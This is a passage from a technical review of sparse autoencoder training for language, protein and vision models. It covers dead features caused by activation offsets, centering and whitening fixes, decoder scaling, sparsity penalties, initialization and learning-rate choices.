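Naihin and Stambler report the most extreme reconstruction errors, from BatchTopK SAEs they trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. On the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms, the reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the inputs. Variance explained was −184, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The other three quarters scored between 0.74 and 0.78. An SAE from other researchers scored −136 on the largest-norm quarter, so the problem was not unique to one run.

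These figures are hard to reconcile with the same SAE's overall score of 0.77. Naihin and Stambler explain that variance within the longest quarter of tokens is small compared with the variance of the whole dataset. But a reconstruction 9.5 times too long has a squared error at least 72 times the token's squared norm. If every token in the quarter had an error that large, the total error would far exceed the total variance and the overall score would be negative. The scores may come from different samples of tokens, or a few tokens may dominate the averages. The result is a reason to check long tokens separately, but 9.5 is not a reliable estimate of how much too long the reconstruction of a typical long token is.

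Naihin and Stambler also tested how much the uneven gradients matter. They compared the standard SAE with one whose encoder depends mostly on a token's direction, and measured how well the single best feature could identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. The standard SAE scored 0.67 and the other scored 0.81. Reweighting the standard loss to equalize gradients between long and short tokens closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the gap, so unequal gradients explain poorly which concepts these SAEs miss. Naihin and Stambler think the effect of a token's length on which features fire matters more.

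In one of Naihin and Stambler's experimental encoders, an SAE on layer 27, each feature learned how strongly its score should depend on the token's length. Around step 5,500, about 43,000 of the 65,536 features died within 500 steps. Naihin and Stambler think that a few features became increasingly sensitive to long tokens and raised the threshold that every other feature had to pass. In a second version, each feature's sensitivity was the sum of a learned value shared by all features and a small offset of its own. The sensitivities then moved together early in training, and only 0.4% of features ended up dead. Standard SAEs don't have this sensitivity setting, so they may not collapse in the same way.

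Delisle and Tan's results link the trouble more directly to massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. At layer 12, 8% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 96% at the last layer. A simple formula gives the size of the error that the dominant direction hides. If this direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

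unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share outside the direction was about 890 times the reported total.

The same gap appears in DINOv2, a model that processes images as small patches. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They also tested versions with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the high-norm patches. The dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 96.2% to about 4%, and the gap almost disappeared.

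Giving large tokens less weight in the loss does not stop their reconstruction errors from harming the language model's predictions. Gao and colleagues rescale every token to the same norm, so first tokens have no extra weight in their training. First tokens were also unusually easy to reconstruct relative to their norm. Yet replacing them with their reconstructions harmed predictions more than doing so at other positions, at layers where their original norms were large. This fits the first token's role as an attention sink, since even a small relative error there can affect the rest of the text.

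## Constant offsets that make features fire always or never

Filtering out high-norm tokens doesn't remove a constant offset, because every token has it. Simon and colleagues studied offsets in 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models and found that a large offset can leave most of a dictionary's features dead before the first training step.

### A constant part and a varying part

At the start of training, the biases are usually zero and the encoder directions are random vectors of length 1. If μ is the mean activation over all tokens, each feature's score splits into two parts:

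w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every token, while the second part, the signal, depends on the token. A feature can respond to content only if its signal is sometimes large enough to change the sign of its score.

In Simon and colleagues' toy case of a coordinate fixed at 1,000, an encoder weight of +0.01 on that coordinate adds 10 to the score on every token, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The other coordinates vary by only about 1 and the encoder direction has length 1, so their contribution to the score has a standard deviation of about 1 and is almost never large enough to cancel a shift of 10. As a result, the feature with the positive weight fires on every token and the one with the negative weight never fires.

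A weight of 0.01 is not unusual, since the entries of a random unit vector with 4,096 coordinates typically have a size of about 0.016. Only features with a much smaller weight on the constant coordinate respond to the token's content.

### Outlier severity and the share of dead features

Simon and colleagues measure the offset with a ratio they call outlier severity:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

σ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each coordinate. In the toy case with 4,096 coordinates, ‖σ‖ is about 64 and γ is about 16. The formula doesn't depend on how many coordinates share the offset, so ten coordinates with a mean of 316 each give the same γ as one with a mean of 1,000.

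γ determines the share of features that are dead at the start of training. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Shifts therefore vary from feature to feature with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. By the same reasoning, a feature's signal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

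A feature never fires if its shift is so negative that even its largest signal can't raise the score above zero. Among N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C is the level that one in N draws from a normal distribution exceeds. For 100,000 tokens, C is 4.26. The share of features with a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d is

P(score never above zero) = Φ(−C / γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The number of coordinates cancels out, and the number of tokens matters little, since C is 3.72 for 10,000 tokens and 4.75 for a million.

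A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a feature must also be among the k largest of n scores on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same k features win on every token. The bar is then roughly constant, and

P(never among the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C / γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The formulas give these shares:

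| γ | Score never above zero | Score always above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | Formula too loose |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 94.2% |
| 8 | 30% | 30% | 97.0% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 42% | 42% | 98.6% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 99.2% |

The third column follows by symmetry, since a random direction is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. In a ReLU SAE at γ = 8, about 30% of features start always on, 30% start dead, and 40% respond to the input. The last column includes the features whose scores are never above zero.

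Both formulas assume random encoder directions, zero biases, nearly independent tokens and normally distributed signals. The TopK formula also needs the shifts to dominate the signals, and it becomes accurate only above γ = 3.

### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data with 50 coordinates and 100 known features, five of which were active on each sample. They added a constant to one coordinate and increased it step by step. The share of dead features rose with γ every time, and the ReLU formula matched the measured values closely. When they kept the offset fixed and changed the variation around it, the results fell on the same curves, so the share of dead features depends on the ratio of offset to variation and not on the offset alone.

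They then measured γ and the initial share of dead features for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 for features whose scores never rose above zero and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. These correlations show that γ ranks layers well, but they don't test the predicted percentages. Two cases support those percentages. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, a protein language model, both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of features dead.

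The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features when signals have heavy tails. In ESM3's layer 29, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some features predicted to be dead still fired occasionally. For some layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M with γ between about 5 and 15, 5% to 15% fewer features were dead than predicted.

Anyone who computes γ should first rescale every token to the same norm, as Simon and colleagues did. With zero biases, a token's norm multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, so it can't change which features fire. But a few high-norm tokens can inflate σ and make γ look too small. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, skipping the rescaling reversed the relationship between γ and dead features, giving a rank correlation of −0.61. In GPT-2, it made γ about 2.5 times too small at the median layer.

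### Which models have large offsets

The worst cases are protein, genomic and vision models. Simon and colleagues report that 50% to 95% of features are unused in many biology and vision networks. The share also varies within a model, from over 80% in ESM3's early layers to under 20% in its later ones.

SAEs trained on language models did much better. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on one middle layer each of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, and for each model they found settings that left no dead features. Before training, 33% of features were dead at layer 11 of GPT-2 and 68% at layer 5 of the smaller ModernBERT. Training can apparently revive dead features when the offsets are this size.

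These are all small language models, and larger ones may have offsets too. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream stay large on most tokens in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They call this pattern residual sinks. Qwen3-Next has no prominent massive activations, and its largest value is only 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the rest. GPT-OSS has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on its real tokens, but still has residual sinks. Removing high-norm tokens from an SAE's inputs would therefore not remove these large coordinates.

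It is unclear how much residual sinks harm SAEs. Qiu and colleagues rank coordinates by their average absolute value, which would also be high for a coordinate that switches between large positive and large negative values, with a mean near zero. They don't report γ or train SAEs.

They explain why a language model can tolerate such a coordinate. In one of their own models, the learned scale after normalization shrinks the coordinate to as little as 0.004 of its normalized value. The coordinate therefore has little direct effect on later layers, and its large value mainly makes the other coordinates smaller during normalization. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the coordinate before this scaling.

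### Why training repairs the damage slowly

An SAE can learn the offset during training. In versions that subtract b_dec from the input, a feature's score is w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i, so the shift disappears once b_dec equals μ. In Simon and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, b_dec reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or below. After 2 million steps, it had reached only about 90% when γ was near 20, and 50% to 70% when γ was 30 or above. In the runs with γ at 30 or above, 75% to 90% of features were still dead at the end.

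Features whose scores are always negative can recover only if b_dec changes, because they get no gradient and their own encoder directions and biases stay fixed. When Simon and colleagues froze b_dec, these features stayed dead. Features that have positive scores but never reach the top k can also recover as the features in the top k gradually fire less strongly, which lowers the score needed to enter it. At γ = 20, this took about 200,000 steps, whether or not b_dec was frozen.

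The bias learns slowly because its effect does not grow with the input. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step when the gradients are consistent. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an entry of b_dec needs about 10 million steps to get from 0 to 1,000. But a 0.0001 change in an encoder weight changes the feature's score by 0.1 when the input coordinate is 1,000, which is 1,000 times the effect of the same change in the bias. Features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does. Simon and colleagues confirmed this with an optimizer that moves every weight by exactly the same amount. Features learned the mean within a few thousand steps, but when the mean's norm was 200 or more, the bias had barely moved after a million steps.

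Once the features reconstruct the mean, they remove the error that would have pushed b_dec towards it. With γ = 20 and all other weights frozen, b_dec reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same γ, but the mean activation has a norm of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. At 0.001, the highest learning rate in the study, each entry of b_dec can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. Over AlphaFold3's 384 coordinates, the bias can therefore move at most about 2,000, or 2.5% of the way to the mean, and it actually covered less than 0.3%.

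### Large activations on always-on features

Features that reconstruct the mean have to fire strongly on every token. Suppose the mean has a norm of 1,000 and the decoder directions have length 1. If 64 active features reconstruct the mean together, their activations must average at least about 16. A single feature that points along the mean must fire at 1,000 to reconstruct it alone.

Comparing contributions with the median norm would not reveal this feature. In the toy case, every token has a norm of about 1,000, so a contribution of 1,000 looks ordinary. But the part of the input that varies has a size ‖σ‖ of only about 64, and the contribution is about 16 times that. In a layer with a constant offset, it is better to compare contributions with ‖σ‖ and to check how often the feature fires.

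Simon and colleagues saw these activations grow and then shrink in synthetic runs at γ = 20. The score needed to reach the top k rose while the features were learning the mean, then dropped sharply once they had learned nearly all of it. The drop also occurred when b_dec was frozen.

Beyond these runs, the study provides little direct evidence about extreme feature activations. For real models, Simon and colleagues mainly count dead features and don't report how strongly the surviving ones fire, nor do they examine loss spikes. They found that most features in the affected layers were dead before any gradient existed, although they had expected outliers to distort the gradients and make training break down gradually. An offset is present from the first step, so it explains features that are dead or always on from the start much better than it explains a sudden jump in loss late in a run.

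### The auxiliary loss for dead features

AuxK, the auxiliary term in Gao and colleagues' TopK loss, trains dead features to reconstruct the error the active features leave. It applies ReLU first, so a feature with a negative score contributes nothing and gets no gradient. AuxK therefore cannot directly revive features whose scores an offset has pushed below zero, and Simon and colleagues found that it doesn't speed up the learning of b_dec either.

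It does prevent some further deaths. When the features that carry the mean begin to fire less strongly, other features' scores fall too, and some drop below zero. At γ = 20, about one feature fell below zero during this period for every two that stopped being shut out by the top-k competition. At γ = 30, the two numbers were about equal. The same happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the share of features shut out by the competition fell by 79 percentage points and the share with permanently negative scores rose by 76.

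AuxK gives features with positive scores a gradient, which helps them stay above zero during this period. On the synthetic data, it prevented almost all of these extra deaths up to γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%.

### Centering the inputs

Subtracting the mean μ from every input removes the shift. Initializing b_dec to μ instead of zero has the same effect without changing the data. The encoder then receives x − μ, and the decoder adds μ back. Because b_dec remains an ordinary trainable bias, this adds no computation at run time.

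Before training, centering reduced the share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, without AuxK. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share also stayed near zero throughout training. Centering changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

The surviving features were also more useful. On synthetic data with γ = 40, each true feature direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with its closest match in the centered dictionary, compared with 0.38 without centering. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a feature that identified them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7:

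| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary with 2,048 features captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times as large. This is good evidence that centering helps in models with large offsets, but weak evidence that it helps in GPT-2, where few features were dead even without it.

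Centering also helped ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, though less reliably. With JumpReLU, dead features fell from 62.8% to zero in the vision model DINOv2-L. They also fell to zero in AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, but more than 640 features were active on each token instead of the target of 64, so a low count of dead features doesn't prove that a dictionary is good.

LayerNorm can't replace centering because it subtracts the average over one token's coordinates, whereas centering subtracts each coordinate's average over all tokens. In the toy case with 4,096 coordinates, subtracting the token's average lowers the constant coordinate from 1,000 by only about 0.24. LayerNorm then rescales the token, which multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so a feature whose score was always negative stays negative. In ESM3, LayerNorm reduced dead features to about 20% after training, but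 the dictionary found fewer concepts than one trained without any preprocessing. On synthetic data, LayerNorm didn't solve the problem at all.

SAE researchers had centered their inputs before, but inconsistently. Simon and colleagues point out that Anthropic initialized b_dec to the mean in 2023 and dropped the step in later recipes, while Gao and colleagues kept it, noting only that it helps training.

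### Mean or geometric median

A few high-norm tokens can distort the mean. Suppose one token in 128 has a norm of 3,040, as the first token in Llama-2-7B does, and the other tokens have norms of about 19 and average to zero. The mean then has a norm of about 24, which is larger than an ordinary token's norm. Subtracting the mean would introduce an offset into every ordinary token.

Simon and colleagues therefore start b_dec at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so distant tokens pull on it much more. In 15 of the 19 models, the two points nearly coincided. In the other four, the mean was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, and the choice made a large difference to the share of dead features before training:

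| Model and layer | No centering | Centered at the mean | Centered at the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

These are the layers where the two methods differed most. In three of the four, centering at the mean was worse than not centering. Two of those three layers are in language models, so the geometric median is the safer choice for language models with massive activations. Simon and colleagues estimated the geometric median from only 500 tokens.

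### When the variance lies in a few directions

Simon and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that centering eliminated feature death in every model they tested, but their detailed results include one clear exception, Evo1. At Evo1's middle layer, centering lowered the initial share of dead features only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of features were still dead after training.

Evo1's activations vary almost entirely along a few directions. Of its 4,096 principal components (the uncorrelated directions that account for the most variance), 4 contain 99% of the variance. The scores of features aligned with these directions vary widely, so these features are in the top k on every token. Other features sometimes have positive scores but never reach the top k. Centering doesn't help because it doesn't change the variance. Simon and colleagues found milder versions of this problem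 in the first layers of four other protein and vision models.

PCA whitening gives all directions the same variance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data to the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances. Whitening reduced the initial share of dead features to zero in all 19 models. Dividing each original coordinate by its own standard deviation lowered the share in Evo1 only from 73% to 49%, because it ignores correlations between coordinates.

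Simon and colleagues use the effective rank, which measures how many directions share the variance, to tell which layers need whitening. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This is a rough guide, since centering alone was enough in three models with values between 1.3% and 1.9%. The lowest value they list for a language model is about 20%.

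A milder concentration may still matter for SAEs trained on other parts of a language model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the number of coordinates, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. In a set of released SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features. Wang and colleagues reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features by initializing the features in the directions where the data varies most and using a modified Adam optimizer. In Evo1, this initialization worked only when it confined all features to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

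Whitening has a cost. If the loss compares whitened inputs with whitened reconstructions, a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as any other, even if it contains mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid this change to the loss by converting the reconstruction back to the original space before computing the squared error. They compared standard and whitened SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B:

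| Measure | ReLU, standard | ReLU, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Success at removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

With whitening, single features detected concepts better in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but reconstruction got slightly worse. Performance on spurious correlations improved only in the ReLU SAEs, and the small drop for TopK was not statistically significant. Whitening includes centering, which Sarawatula and Klindt did not test separately, so the improvement may not come from the equal variances alone.

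Whitening should also shrink high-norm tokens, although neither study tested this. If one token in 128 has a huge value along some direction and the others are near zero, its whitened value is √127, or about 11, however large the original was. An ordinary whitened token with 4,096 coordinates has a norm of about 64, so the large token no longer stands out. But if training converts reconstructions back to the original space before computing the loss, as in Sarawatula and Klindt's method, errors along that direction are scaled back up and can still dominate the loss.

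## Scale, initialization and step size inside the autoencoder

Feature activations can become extreme even when the inputs contain no high-norm tokens and no constant offset. One reason is that multiplying a feature's encoder direction and bias by c and dividing its decoder direction by c makes its activation c times larger but leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The sparsity method determines whether training favors a large c, a small c or neither.

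### How each sparsity method affects the scale

Multiplying every activation f_i by a constant c and dividing every decoder vector by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but multiplies a plain L1 penalty, λf_i per feature, by c. Halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors therefore halves the penalty. Unless something prevents this, activations shrink towards zero and decoder vectors keep growing, so the extreme values appear in the decoder weights.

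If the penalty is λf_i‖d_i‖ instead, c cancels out and the loss is the same at every scale. The final length of d_i then depends on the initial weights and the optimizer's updates.

TopK has no penalty, but it ranks features by their raw scores, so it can favor large activations with short decoder directions. Suppose k is 1. Feature A has a score of 200 and a decoder direction of length 0.01, and feature B has a score of 5 and a decoder direction of length 1. TopK keeps A, which contributes 2, and drops B, which would have contributed 5. No gradient pushes A's score up, since a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change the selection. But features that happen to have long encoder directions are selected more often and get more training, while others may never fire.

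Scale also affects how stable a feature is during training. At a learning rate of 0.0002, an ordinary Adam step can move a decoder direction with 4,096 entries by up to 0.0128. If the feature fires at 2 and its decoder direction has length 1, this step changes the reconstruction by about 0.03. If the feature fires at 200 and its decoder direction has length 0.01, the same step changes the reconstruction by about 2.6, which is more than the feature's whole contribution of 2. Long decoder directions instead magnify every change in the encoder.

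### Fixing the decoder length

The simplest remedy is to keep every decoder direction at length 1. McDougall and colleagues rescale the directions after every update, so each feature's activation equals its contribution. *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025), a set of practical tips, recommends the same constraint. The constraint does not limit contributions, so a token with a very large norm still produces large activations.

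McDougall and colleagues also remove part of the gradient before Adam receives it. If g is the gradient for a decoder direction d_i of length 1, they replace it with

g − (g · d_i) d_i

The subtracted part of the gradient would only change the length of d_i, and rescaling would undo that change. But if it were not subtracted, it would still enter Adam's running averages. If it were ten times as large as the rest of the gradient, it could make the average squared gradient about 100 times larger and the useful steps about ten times smaller. Rescaling is still necessary after the subtraction because Adam divides each entry by a different number, which reintroduces some change in length.

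Researchers disagree about whether this subtraction helps. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*, suspect that it adds noise to Adam's running average and makes training less efficient, but they did not test this separately.

### Letting the decoder length vary

In April 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing the decoder lengths and multiplied each feature's L1 penalty by its decoder length ‖d_i‖ instead. Its researchers considered this the most important change since their 2023 recipe, which often produced many dead or nearly identical features in large dictionaries. With the new recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and dictionaries with several million features trained without problems. The recipe also changed in other ways, and Anthropic did not test every change separately.

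He et al. applied the same idea to TopK. Their encoder ranks features by their contribution, f_i‖d_i‖, and keeps the top 50, so it would choose feature B in the example above. If the decoder directions are orthogonal and every feature fires at the best strength, keeping a feature lowers the squared error by the square of its contribution, so this ranking selects the features that reduce the error most.

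In He and colleagues' comparison, the version with decoder directions of length 1 explained at least 0.05 less of the variance. They suspect bugs in their implementation of that version, so the result is weak evidence for the new ranking. They also kept all other settings the same, but a learning rate that works for free decoder lengths may not be the best for fixed lengths. They did not test free decoder lengths with selection on raw scores, the combination most likely to produce large activations.

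In one comparison, Anthropic left the decoder lengths free in a Gated SAE but not in a TopK SAE. Both approaches remain in use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) initializes its baseline SAEs with decoder vectors of length 0.1 and rescales activations by the decoder length.

### How sparsity penalties treat large activations

Once the scale is fixed or cancels out, the shape of the penalty determines how heavily it penalizes a large contribution. The table shows the penalty on one feature and the push towards zero, which is how fast that penalty rises with the contribution. All three penalties have a strength of 1. The L0 penalty adds a fixed amount per active feature, as in JumpReLU, and the last penalty is tanh(4f_i‖d_i‖), which levels off at 1.

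| Contribution | L1 cost | L1 push | L0 cost | L0 push | Tanh cost | Tanh push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The L1 cost grows with the contribution, but the push doesn't. If one feature with a decoder direction of length 1 has to reconstruct a component of size a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, and the best activation is

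f = a − λ/2

With λ = 5, Anthropic's default in April 2024, the L1 penalty takes 2.5 off every activation. That is 25% of an activation of 10 but only 0.25% of an activation of 1,000, so the penalty does little to restrain a single feature that reconstructs a token with a huge norm by itself. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, name this shrinkage and dead features as the two standard problems of L1 penalties.

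An L1 penalty is more effective than an L0 or tanh penalty against features that cancel each other. If two such features each fire at 250 on a token of length 50, their L1 penalty is ten times that of a single well-aligned feature. With L0 or tanh, the pair's penalty is only about twice as large, however strongly the two fire.

Weak restraint on strong activations may have another drawback. In February 2024, Anthropic reported that SAEs with a tanh penalty preserved more of the language model's performance at the same sparsity than SAEs with L1, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, because many more of them fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs. Changing the penalty's two parameters didn't fix this. The researchers considered whether L1 works partly because it penalizes strong activations, but under a simple version of that theory, a strong enough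 tanh penalty would remove the frequent features, and it didn't.

An L0 penalty can also leave features that fire too often, so McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty for these. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this prevented high-frequency features from forming. The second penalty depends on how often a feature fires, not how strongly, so it does not limit large activations.

### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

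Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty in January 2025, this time combined with JumpReLU. The loss has three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(4 f_i‖d_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − f_i) ‖d_i‖

where θ_i is the feature's threshold. At Anthropic's input scale, a contribution of 1 is less than 2% of a typical token's norm in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Anything above that can grow at almost no extra cost in the tanh term.

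The third part, the pre-act loss, is a small penalty on features that don't fire, with λ_P = 0.000003. Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead features. The printed formula uses f_i, which is zero for every inactive feature, so the penalty would mainly lower the threshold and shorten the decoder vector. The name "pre-act" suggests that the term uses the score before the threshold is applied, in which case the penalty would also raise the scores of inactive features.

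Anthropic describes the recipe as a starting point and had not extensively tested its individual parts. It doesn't report how often features fire, so it is unclear whether the problem from February 2024 disappeared. The suggested strength of the tanh penalty is "around 10" in one place, but the default is 20 in another.

Decode Research later added the recipe to its software library. Its guide describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train than the original JumpReLU penalty, though with more settings to choose. The original works best with 2 billion or more training tokens. The guide gives no figures on activation sizes or loss spikes, so it supports the claim that the recipe is practical but not the claim that it prevents extreme activations.

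Scale may explain part of the difference. For inputs with 4,096 coordinates, Anthropic's window for estimating the thresholds' gradients is about 3% of a typical input's norm, compared with 0.1% in Gemma Scope 2. With a wider window, more tokens contribute to adjusting each threshold. Decode Research recommends a wider window if the number of active features doesn't fall. But Anthropic also uses the estimated gradient to train the other weights, so the window isn't the only change.

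### Initialization

Many recipes start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, with random directions and zero biases. The initial reconstruction then depends on the decoder length ℓ, the number of features M and the number of coordinates d. About half of the scores are positive, and on average each active feature adds ℓ²/d of the input to the reconstruction. In total, the reconstruction contains the input multiplied by

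a = Mℓ² / (2d)

plus some random error. The expected squared error, divided by the squared norm of the input, is about

(a − 1)² + aℓ²

For 4,096 coordinates and an SAE that keeps every positive score, this gives:

| Features | Error with ℓ = 0.1 | Error with ℓ = 1 | Error with ℓ = √(2d/M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.92 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 131,072 | 0.71 | 241 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | about 16,000 | 0.008 |
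| 34 million | about 1,600 | about 17 million | 0.0002 |

An SAE that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. In the second column, the error falls until the dictionary has roughly a million features, then rises steeply. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers observed that the initial reconstruction loss rose with dictionary size. They thought this might cause problems in very large dictionaries, and that a better initialization might make gradient clipping unnecessary.

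The last column gives the length that makes a equal to 1. He and colleagues use this length, which is 0.5 and 0.25 for their two dictionary sizes. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to another software library, recommends searching for the scale that gives the lowest initial error on real activations. This search is safer than the formula when the activations are far from random.

Gemma Scope 2 starts with length 1 and a very low threshold, so the third column approximates it reasonably well. The released SAEs show that a run can recover from a bad start. TopK is less affected because it never sums thousands of features. With 64 of 32,768 features active and length 1, its initial error is only about 0.9.

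Anthropic's January 2025 recipe removes the dependence on dictionary size in two ways. It multiplies the copied encoder weights by d/M, and it chooses each encoder bias so that about 10,000 features fire on each input, regardless of dictionary size. The published description is ambiguous about the threshold. It defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and then sets t to 0.1, which would make the threshold about 1.1. Decode Research sets the threshold itself to 0.1.

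The threshold affects the reconstruction error at the start of training. With 131,072 features, 4,096 coordinates and random directions, a threshold of 0.1 gives a reconstruction about 0.3 times the input and an error of about 0.5. A threshold of 1.1 gives a reconstruction about 3 times the input and an error of nearly 5. Checking the initial loss before a long run is therefore worthwhile when copying the recipe.

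### Learning rate and warmup

Adam's first step moves every weight by nearly the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny. This is because the correction for empty running averages makes the two averages equal to the current gradient and its square. A learning rate warmup keeps these early steps small. The effect of a step also depends on the decoder length, since the same movement turns a short direction further:

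| Recipe | Learning rate | Initial decoder length | Largest turn in an ordinary full step | Learning rate warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 32,768 features | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 5.8° | 10,000 steps, from 0 |
| He and colleagues, 131,072 features | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 11.6° | 10,000 steps, from 0 |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 1.8° | None described |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 0.0002 | about 0.58 | 1.3° | None described |
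| McDougall and colleagues | 0.00007 | 1 | 0.3° | 1,000 steps, from a tenth of the full rate |

The angles assume a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each changing by the full learning rate, with the combined step at right angles to the vector's current direction. The recipe with the largest turns also has the longest warmup, which makes sense, but none of these groups reports comparing runs with and without warmup. The example in Decode Research's guide has no learning rate warmup. The best evidence that step size alone can make an SAE diverge is still Gao and colleagues' finding that the highest workable learning rate falls as the dictionary grows.

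Most recipes also introduce sparsity gradually. Anthropic raised its penalty from zero over the first 5% of training in 2024 and over the whole run in 2025, and McDougall et al. do so over 50,000 steps. He et al. start their TopK SAEs with 4,096 active features and reduce this to 50 over the first 10% of training. In the run they show, almost all features were active throughout. Without the gradual reduction, features began activating only about a third of the way through. Both runs ended with the same error, so the schedule mainly affected how early the features became useful.

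### Reviving dead features

Resampling, which gives dead features new weights during training, could plausibly trigger a loss spike. Adam's first step after a long run of zero gradients can be about 32 times the learning rate when β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999. With β1 = 0.9, the first step is about 3 times the learning rate, but the steps grow to about 6.6 times after a dozen steps if the gradient stays the same. Resetting Adam's moving averages to zero doesn't help if its step counter keeps running, because Adam then no longer corrects for the averages starting at zero.

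Some practitioners lower the learning rate after resampling and then raise it again. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an informal post about a one-layer model, guesses that this is the third most important of five parts of the training recipe, behind dictionary size and resampling itself but ahead of the learning rate. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a score for the consistency of decoder directions jumped to 0.888 after resampling and later fell below the score of runs without resampling. This is evidence that resampling can disturb training measurements, but it doesn't show that resampling causes a spike in the loss or the activations.

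Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, add a second loss for features that have not fired for 2 million tokens. The SAE runs these features alone, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that negative pre-activations also get a gradient. It rescales their combined output to half the length of the current reconstruction error and trains them to match that error. The exponential can produce large numbers, but the rescaling limits the size of the output.

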